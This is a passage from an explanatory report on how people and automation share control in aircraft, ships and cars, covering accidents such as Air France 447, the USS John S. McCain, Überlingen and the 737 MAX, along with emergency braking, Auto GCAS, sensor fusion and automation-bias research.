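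The aircraft could still fly, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to set a known nose angle and engine power, then wait for the readings to return. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a summary of the official findings. The copilot at the controls, startled and working in turbulence, pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. This happened less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

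Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down, but the pilot mostly kept pulling it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the ocean about three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, could not fully establish why the crew misread the situation, but the cockpit gave them several misleading cues. The crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast (AeroSafety World, 2012). The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, at times indicated nose up, and the pilot may have followed it, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed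 Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). No instrument showed the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed fell very low, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. As a result, lowering the nose, the correct response, could restart the alarm.

Mode confusion, the human-factors term for acting as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another, may have played a part here. Pulling back hard on the stick is much safer in normal law than in alternate law. The other copilot read the change of law aloud from a display, but there is no way to know whether the pilot flying understood what it meant. The crew's broader failure was a lack of situation awareness. They had plenty of information, including a loud and correct warning, but never recognized the stall that would have explained it.

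### USS John S. McCain

The collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* is a clearer case of mode confusion. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the busy Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage course and speed together, and ordered the crew to move engine control to the next console. The crew mistakenly moved the steering as well.

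The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported that the ship had lost steering. The steering still worked, but from the other console, according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The crew then slowed only one propeller because the two throttles were not linked, and the imbalance turned the ship left. A sailor at an emergency steering station in the stern took control, unaware that the station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, and the ship swung harder left, according to the Naval Safety Command. Control changed hands several more times. The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker, and the collision killed ten sailors. The ships collided within three minutes of the sudden turn, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

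The crew had put the steering system in a backup manual mode, which let a sailor at one console take over the steering without the agreement of the sailor at the other. The NTSB blamed the Navy's lack of oversight for inadequate training and procedures, and listed this mode among the contributing factors. It also found that the touch-screen controls made the errors more likely. Several of the sailors on watch normally served on another ship with significantly different steering controls. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, Professional Mariner reports. With a pair of physical levers, anyone nearby can see when one is further forward than the other.

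The *McCain* accident shows that a handover can fail even between trained people on the same bridge if the equipment does not make clear who has control. It is not evidence of how well people supervise an autonomous system, because none was steering the ship.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines need fewer pilots on board. The sleeping pilot would have to be woken before taking over. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

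The first difficulty is grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can impair a person for up to 35 minutes. The project's own simulator tests found no effect on crew performance, but they had few participants, and in the engine-fire test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit before the fire started. Crews did report trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest. A captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to wait out a fixed recovery period. Most participants in another of the project's experiments found such a period hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic.

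Some emergencies leave a pilot no time to recover from sleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

The pilot flying alone might also fall ill or fall asleep. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that can match another pilot, who can notice sweating or odd behaviour and ask questions. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. About 80 per cent of the crews in the sleep experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Toilet breaks are also a safety problem when the only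 other pilot is asleep.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned.

Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they plan to use, so the study could not test whether better technology would close the gap. It shows that equal safety has not been demonstrated, but it does not show that the idea is dangerous. Air France 447 is still a reason for caution, because two pilots were awake at the controls and stalled the aircraft before a third could return from his rest.

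### Avoiding a sudden handover

The simplest improvement is to give people more time. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that see further ahead and cars that warn one another, and they expect new kinds of alarm to help little. They also suggest that people doing other tasks use a mounted display, which leaves their hands free. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adjusting the warning time to the situation. A driver needs longer in heavy traffic than on an empty road.

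Another approach is to transfer control gradually. A car could return the steering first and keep managing its speed until the driver had adjusted. In shared control, the driver and the machine steer together. A motor gently turns the wheel towards the machine's planned path, and the driver can feel this and follow or resist it. As the driver's steering becomes steadier, the motor can apply less force. The Ford and Nissan systems that stay on when a driver nudges the wheel are a mild form of shared control.

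Both methods give the driver time to get a feel for the car before taking full responsibility for it. But they also add intermediate states, which create more chances to be wrong about who is doing what. The *McCain*'s captain split steering and engine control between two people to make the helmsman's job easier, and the confusion began with that split. A gradual handover therefore needs an unmistakable signal of which functions the person now has.

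The most dependable design is Level 4, which does not need the person to respond. Mercedes now plans to go directly to Level 4, and Burzer forecasts production after 2030. Driverless taxis already work this way, with remote staff to help when one gets stuck. Stopping is not always safe, because other drivers may hit a car standing in a motorway lane, as the two BlueCruise drivers did. A ship can often slow down or hold its position if it has enough open water. An airliner has to keep flying until someone or something lands it. Garmin's Autoland, approved in 2020 for some small aircraft, can pick an airport and land there if the pilot collapses, but airliners do not yet have an equivalent.

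## Automatic protection that can overrule the operator

After a takeover request, a person has to take over from the machine. With protective automation, the person drives or flies as usual, and the machine takes over for a few seconds if the person fails to act or does something dangerous. People are bad at watching for rare emergencies, but a computer can do it for years without a lapse in attention. However, the machine will sometimes be wrong and overrule a person who is right.

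### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or both to measure the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision. When that time gets too short, the car warns the driver. It then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver is pressing the pedal too gently.

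How short is too short depends on the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking starts. Hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road then takes about 12 metres.

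Suppose the driver looks up and sees a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The collision is 1.4 seconds away, which is too soon for the driver to brake, so the cars collide at full speed. AEB could start braking as late as 12 metres away and still stop the car just short. If it started at 8 metres, the car would hit the stationary one at about 29 km/h, with a third of its original kinetic energy.

| Speed | Distance while reacting (1.5 s) | Braking distance | Latest moment to brake for a stationary car |
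|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 12 m | 0.9 s before impact |
| 100 km/h | 42 m | 48 m | 1.7 s before impact |
| 130 km/h | 54 m | 81 m | 2.3 s before impact |

To stop in time, a car must start braking at least v/2a before the projected impact, where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so faster cars must brake earlier. At 130 km/h, the software must have confirmed an obstacle 81 metres away, while an alert driver may still be planning to steer round it. Braking early enough to prevent a crash therefore causes false alarms. Uber and Ford both accepted weaker braking to avoid them, with the results described earlier.

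AEB still prevents many crashes. The best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its main study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), a summary by MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the partnership. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that cars with AEB had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and 55 per cent fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes grew from 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models to 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models.

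The study counted a car as having AEB if the factory had fitted it, even if the driver had switched it off, so the effect of a working system may be somewhat larger. A separate PARTS analysis used each vehicle's actual mileage and found a 50 per cent reduction, so the benefit is unlikely to come from owners of newer cars driving less.

Pedestrians and cyclists benefit much less. MITRE reports only 9 per cent fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, although IIHS has estimated 25 to 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. Darkness is probably part of the problem, since 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

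These results are far better than those for Level 2 driving, where IIHS found no additional safety benefit in the BMW and Nissan systems it studied. A likely reason is that people with AEB still have to drive the car themselves, so they have little new opportunity to look at a phone. If they look at one anyway, AEB can brake for them.

### The US braking rule and false alarms

Most new American cars already have AEB, because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it. That promise covered only low-speed systems, so NHTSA wrote a rule with stricter tests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car has to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62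 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also has to brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. The Mustang in San Antonio was doing 74.7 mph, a speed at which the rule would require AEB to brake but not to prevent the crash.

The main US carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has paused the case while the government reviews the rule. The deadline for most carmakers is still 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change still needs a public comment period and a final rule. The agency argues that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests.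 Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the same government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking, which is a real problem. France told a UN meeting in September 2025 that its authorities had received hundreds of reports of it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). Such reports don't show how often false braking happens, and some may describe justified braking. The carmakers' representative replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator.

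The UN rule for cars requires an override of this kind. According to the industry portal MarkLines, a driver can take back control at any time through a deliberate action, such as steering or flooring the accelerator. Under the rule, false alarms should also not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off. That risk limits how cautious a protective system can be in practice.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

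Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be concentrating on a target, lose track of which way is up, or pass out in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. These crashes account for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA.

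Auto GCAS continuously works out where the jet is, how it is moving and what path it would follow if it began to recover now. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity), then returns control to the pilot.

The calculation is similar to the one for braking. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5g pull curves its path with a radius of about a kilometre, and the jet loses about another 140 metres before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, Auto GCAS has to act about 240 metres above the ground, or 2.4 seconds before impact. The real system uses a much more detailed model of the aircraft and needs a safety margin, but it works on this timescale.

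The system is designed to act this late. A pilot attacking a ground target dives toward it on purpose, and an automatic pull-up five seconds early would ruin the attack. Pilots call such an unnecessary intervention a nuisance activation. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, describes a design rule that the system should activate only when it has to prevent a collision with the ground. By then an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. The system therefore rarely overrides a competent pilot, which gives pilots good reason to trust it and leave it on.

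One of the first jets Auto GCAS saved was in a steep strafing dive. A programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system "kicked on at the very last possible second". In another case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student came round in time to pull harder.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when he announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. This is stronger evidence than most claims about accidents avoided, because the system acts only moments before a crash, although nobody can prove that all 13 pilots would have died. The figures leave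 out nuisance activations, in which the system intervenes unnecessarily. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but this describes its capability, not a measured reduction.

The system is also on the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

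### Limits on what an airline pilot can do

Many airliners have flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. On modern Airbus aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal law, the standard control mode, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, and they keep it just short of a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A crew that suddenly sees a hillside can therefore pull back as hard as possible without judging where the stall begins.

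Boeing chose softer limits for the 777 and 787. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. This lets the pilot overrule the computer when it is wrong, but gives less protection against pilot error than the Airbus design.

Computers can be wrong even with several sensors. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising near Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A flaw in the filtering software let through spikes with a particular timing. The flight computers reacted to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down twice. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling, before the crew landed safely.

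Air France 447 had the opposite problem. Its computers turned off the stall protection because the speed readings were unreliable. That was a reasonable precaution, but the aircraft stalled less than a minute later. A system that switches itself off when its information is poor can leave operators without help when conditions are hardest for them.

### Two orders over Überlingen

The traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, usually issues instructions without moving the controls. It uses radio signals exchanged between aircraft to estimate the time until another aircraft is closest. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic, then, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, instructs them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. On most airliners the pilots follow the instruction by hand, though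 on some newer Airbus models the autopilot can do it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

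Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order to descend, and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided 43 seconds after the controller's first order, killing all 71 people on board.

Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed them. Without TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended beneath a Boeing that remained level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller could not see what TCAS had ordered, and TCAS did not receive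 the controller's instructions.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions priority and treated TCAS as an additional aid. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. They also require a controller who learns of such an order to stop directing the aircraft until the traffic conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its orders when one crew goes the wrong way.

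Giving priority to the machine makes sense here because it has more recent data on the two aircraft's heights and can coordinate both crews within seconds. The controller's view of the wider traffic is more useful earlier on. But the main benefit is that both crews follow the same source, because a crew with half a minute left cannot work out whether the machine or the controller has better information.

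### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At steep nose angles, this tended to push the nose up more than pilots of the older models would expect. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new aircraft handle like the older ones. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

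The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high from the start. MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off. The captain raised it with the trim switches on the control column, which adjust the tail, but MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after he stopped. This happened more than 20 times before he handed control to the copilot, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

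The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval, which helped the company argue that pilots of older 737s did not need simulator training for the MAX. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not know that Boeing had since made MCAS much more powerful. Boeing also assumed that a crew would quickly recognise any malfunction as a familiar tail-trim fault and switch off the electric trim. A different crew had switched it off on the same aircraft the day before, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit.

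Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. A sensor had failed again. This crew did switch off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

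Auto GCAS also takes the controls from a pilot near the ground, but its designers made nearly the opposite choices:

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Combines navigation, aircraft performance and terrain data, with checks for bad data | One sensor, with no comparison against the other |
| Authority | One brief recovery, then returns control | Large nose-down movements, repeated without limit |
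| Disclosure | Pilots know about it and how it behaves | Absent from the pilots' manual until after the first crash |
| Override | A dedicated pilot override | Pulling back on the column did not stop it; the trim switches stopped it only briefly |
| Effect of a mistaken activation | Usually takes the jet away from the ground | Takes the airliner towards the ground |

Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because the Ethiopian crew crashed after Boeing had revealed the system. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both accidents. But the Qantas dives show that designers cannot rely on spare sensors alone, so limiting the system's authority also matters. If the system had been limited to a single small push, the Lion Air captain could have corrected it.

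Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagree substantially. It now acts once for each genuine event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland has far more authority than any of these systems, since it takes over the rest of the flight. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses a runway based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel and runway length. It announces its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it with a button.

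Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure, according to McMillin, in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland engaged, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. The aircraft landed itself near Denver. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Even old aircraft can have this protection. This one dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland ten months before the emergency, King Air Magazine reports.

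Garmin designed the system to rescue an incapacitated crew, but these pilots were conscious and could have taken over. It was still a useful test, because loss of pressure can leave a pilot confused but confident, and a system that starts without waiting for the pilot's judgement is valuable then. One successful landing gives little evidence of how often Autoland would fail.

### When overruling a person works

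Emergency braking and Auto GCAS have the strongest records, and both prevent outcomes that practically everyone wants to avoid. A driver about to hit a parked car usually does not intend to, so the system can overrule the driver without having to infer what they want. This would be much harder with a decision like whether to divert to another airport, where a sensible pilot might have reasons that the software does not account for.

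The consequences of a mistake matter as much as how often mistakes happen. An unnecessary pull-up usually spoils a fighter pilot's training run or attack. An unnecessary stop on an empty street delays a driver by a few seconds, but on a busy motorway it can cause the kind of crash that AEB is meant to prevent. Designers can tolerate more false alarms where the automatic action leads to a safer state, but should demand much better evidence where it does not.

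The case for easy override is less clear, because it helps operators who are confidently wrong as well as those who are right. The pilot of Air France 447 kept pulling back through a stall warning. With good data, a hard limit would have stopped him, while a soft one might not have. But on the Qantas flight, a hard limit acting on bad data injured passengers. How firmly a machine should resist its operator therefore depends on how reliably it can detect that its data is wrong. If it can't do this well, the safer choice is a brief action that the operator knows about and can cancel with an instinctive movement, such as pressing the accelerator.

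These conditions do not carry over easily to every vehicle or weapon. A large ship may need several minutes to turn or stop, so its software cannot wait until the last second. An automatic defensive gun has as little time to act as a fighter, but nobody can reverse a shot at the wrong aircraft.

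## Displays and advice that leave the decision to a person

Augmented intelligence leaves every decision to a person, unlike emergency braking, which takes a decision away from the driver for a second or two. Of the four functions, gathering and analysing information are highly automated, choosing is only partly automated, and the system takes no action until the person orders it.

Leaving the decision to a person avoids sudden handovers, and a machine with bad data cannot push an aircraft's nose down by itself. But the person decides using information the machine has put together, and has to notice when that information or the machine's advice is wrong.

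### One symbol for each aircraft

In older fighters, pilots spent minutes setting up radar scans and compared several displays to judge whether a blip on one screen and a warning on another came from the same aircraft. Later designs put all the sensors' tracks (running estimates of where each object is) on one screen. Skaff (2013), of Lockheed Martin, notes that this gave pilots a single place to look but cluttered the screen, because every sensor drew its own symbol for the same aircraft.

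Lockheed Martin's F-35 uses sensor fusion, in which software combines the readings into one track per object. The jet has a radar, receivers that pick up other aircraft's transmissions, a targeting camera, six infrared cameras that together see in every direction, and a radio system that helps identify friends. It also receives data from other aircraft. Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018), in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, describe what happens to each new reading:

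1. The software decides whether the reading belongs to an object it is already tracking or to a new one.
2. It updates the object's position and velocity, and estimates how far off they may be.
3. It updates its estimate of what the object is and whose side it is on, with a level of confidence.
4. About once a second, it ranks the tracks by priority, checks what information each one lacks, and points a sensor at the gap.

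Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for fusion, in which 35 aircraft are near an F-35. The infrared cameras may detect all 35 but give only a direction for each and cannot tell friend from foe. The receivers pick up 22, and the radar has a clear view of six. Two jets that see the same target from different places can triangulate its position. The pilot gets one map of all 35 aircraft, with distances and identities.

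The map appears on a wide touchscreen. The helmet visor shows flight data, aiming symbols and camera images across a field of 30 by 40 degrees, and sensors track the pilot's head to keep the symbols in the right place. Because the infrared cameras cover every direction, the pilot can look down and see the ground through the floor. The helmet replaces the head-up display, the glass plate in front of the pilot in other fighters, so a fault in the helmet matters more. Early gun tests revealed faulty aiming symbols in the helmet, according to *F-35 JSF*, the Pentagon's test report for fiscal 2016.

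### When the software merges the wrong things

Matching readings to objects is where fusion most easily goes wrong. Suppose two sensors report aircraft 300 metres apart, and each report could be off by 200 metres. There may be one aircraft or two. A strict matching rule will sometimes draw two symbols for one aircraft, and a loose rule will sometimes draw one symbol for two. Coraluppi (2024), in a lecture on tracking, lists four ways for a tracker to fail:

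| Error | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| False track | An aircraft that does not exist |
| Missed target | Empty sky where there is an aircraft |
| Fragmented track | One aircraft that disappears and comes back as a new one |
| Swapped tracks | Two aircraft that have exchanged labels |

Swapped labels are probably the most dangerous error for a fighter pilot, because the display shows no sign of a problem while a friend is labeled as an enemy. With separate screens, a pilot could notice that the radar and the infrared camera disagreed. Combining their data can reduce that disagreement to a lower confidence figure or hide it altogether.

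The F-35 had these problems for years. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes the Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, as saying that the jet's infrared cameras had high rates of false alarms and false tracks in 2014. Gilmore (2016), describing early software, told the Senate that faults in fusion and other systems produced "ambiguous threat displays", and that fusion got worse when several F-35s flew together. Pilots also could not confirm the coordinates they had loaded into satellite-guided bombs, so they could not check where a strike they approved would land. Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) reports that pilots learned to turn off some sensors to get rid of duplicate tracks. Gilmore called this workaround "unacceptable for combat" because it gave up the benefit of having several sensors.

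Lemons and colleagues explain that Lockheed Martin tried to reduce display clutter in the last software builds of the F-35's main development phase. They also cite a 2017 exercise in which F-35s scored 20 simulated kills for each loss. That ratio suggests the whole aircraft works well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fusion, because stealth, tactics and training also contributed.

More recent complaints are mostly about unstable software. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), warns that pilots may have to reset the mission systems in flight. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the maintenance system does not log resets automatically and pilots under-report them. The programme fielded no new combat capability that year. The jets were flying missions over Iran when the findings came out in March, according to Bloomberg Government's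 *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026).

Data fusion that works well in one aircraft may not work well elsewhere. Mitchell (2024), in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion*, explains that engineers tune fusion programs to one platform's sensors and a limited range of targets. A display that relies on fusion therefore has an operational design domain, as a driving system does, but its user may have no way to tell when the display is operating outside that domain.

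### Rare threats and false alarms

Even an accurate aid gives mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Suppose 1 contact in 200 is hostile, and the aid flags 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 20,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and the aid flags 95 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged contact is hostile is:

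95 / (95 + 995) ≈ 8.7%

So about ten alarms in eleven are false, though it would be easy to describe the aid as "95 per cent accurate". Catching more of the hostile contacts hardly helps, while flagging fewer harmless ones helps a lot:

| Aid | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 9% |
| Flags 99% of hostile contacts | 9% |
| Flags 1% of harmless contacts | 32% |
| Flags 0.5% of harmless contacts | 49% |
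| Two independent aids, both of which flag the contact | 64% |

The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a contact is hostile from 0.5 per cent to about 9 per cent. That is a good reason to look more closely, but not to shoot. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, including searches by software that proposes targets.

The last row of the table applies only if the two aids are independent. If the second aid repeats what the first one sent it, the chance is still 9 per cent, but an operator who sees two alarms may believe it is 64 per cent. To guard against this, the F-35's designers had each jet build its own map from everything it receives but send other aircraft only what its own sensors have measured. Lockheed Martin's scientist called second-hand reports "rumors". Without this rule, one jet's mistake could come back to it and look like confirmation.

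### Advice on a ship's bridge

Ships' officers have used a simpler aid for decades. A radar plotting system tracks another ship's echoes, calculates its motion relative to the officers' own ship, and predicts how close the two will come and when. If the other ship is six nautical miles away, closing at 20 knots and due to pass half a mile off, the closest approach is about 18 minutes away. The system sounds an alarm if the predicted distance falls below a limit the officer has set, and the officer decides whether to turn.

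The prediction is less exact than it looks. At six miles, an error of five degrees in the other ship's relative course moves the passing point by about half a mile, so two ships with the same predicted passing distance could collide or miss comfortably. Errors of this size are quite possible in the first minute of tracking, and the prediction also fails if either ship turns.

Newer aids add cameras. Orca AI, for example, sells a system that uses daylight and thermal cameras to spot vessels and highlight the risky ones. The cameras can help officers notice small boats, which may reflect radar poorly and often do not transmit their position. But an officer who gets used to the highlights may stop searching for boats the cameras missed. International rules still require a lookout by sight and hearing.

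### Trusting an aid the right amount

John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of this problem in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argue that how much people rely on automation depends largely on how much they trust it, especially when it is too complex to understand fully. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust the machine too much will misuse it, and those who trust it too little will ignore help they need.

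Trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong for a particular task, because an aid may be much better at some tasks than others. Lee and See therefore also consider how closely a person's trust tracks differences in capability between functions and from one moment to the next. A pilot might rightly trust a diversion aid's fuel figures but not its estimate of how busy an airport will be.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

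Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses a problem or gives wrong advice in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simplified flying task with gauges that were always correct, and some also had an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid missed almost none. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, most of the professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

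People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread correct data about an airliner.

### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested advice on a decision that airline pilots face in practice. They put 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports, with the weather, runways, flying time and fuel for each. Each pilot had one of four versions. The first showed only the table. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, and the fourth combined these highlights with the emergency recommendations.

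Each pilot faced three diversions. In the last one, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the aid's top choice was Hanover. Hanover was the usual alternative, so many other flights would be heading there as well and it would fill up. The aid did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything missing from the table, then counted how many chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

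| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the mistake as pilots with only the table (p = 0.02), but the sample was very small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.9 to 39. The result would also narrowly fail a strict correction for the three comparisons the researchers made. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with only the table did not mention traffic, so they may have been partly lucky. The differences for the other two versions were not statistically significant.

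The result is more convincing because both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had first set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. The highlights also skewed pilots' attention, because the aid marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative. Pilots without highlights ignored the wet runways or dismissed them briefly. Pilots with highlights also judged them harmless, but many found the red hard to ignore.

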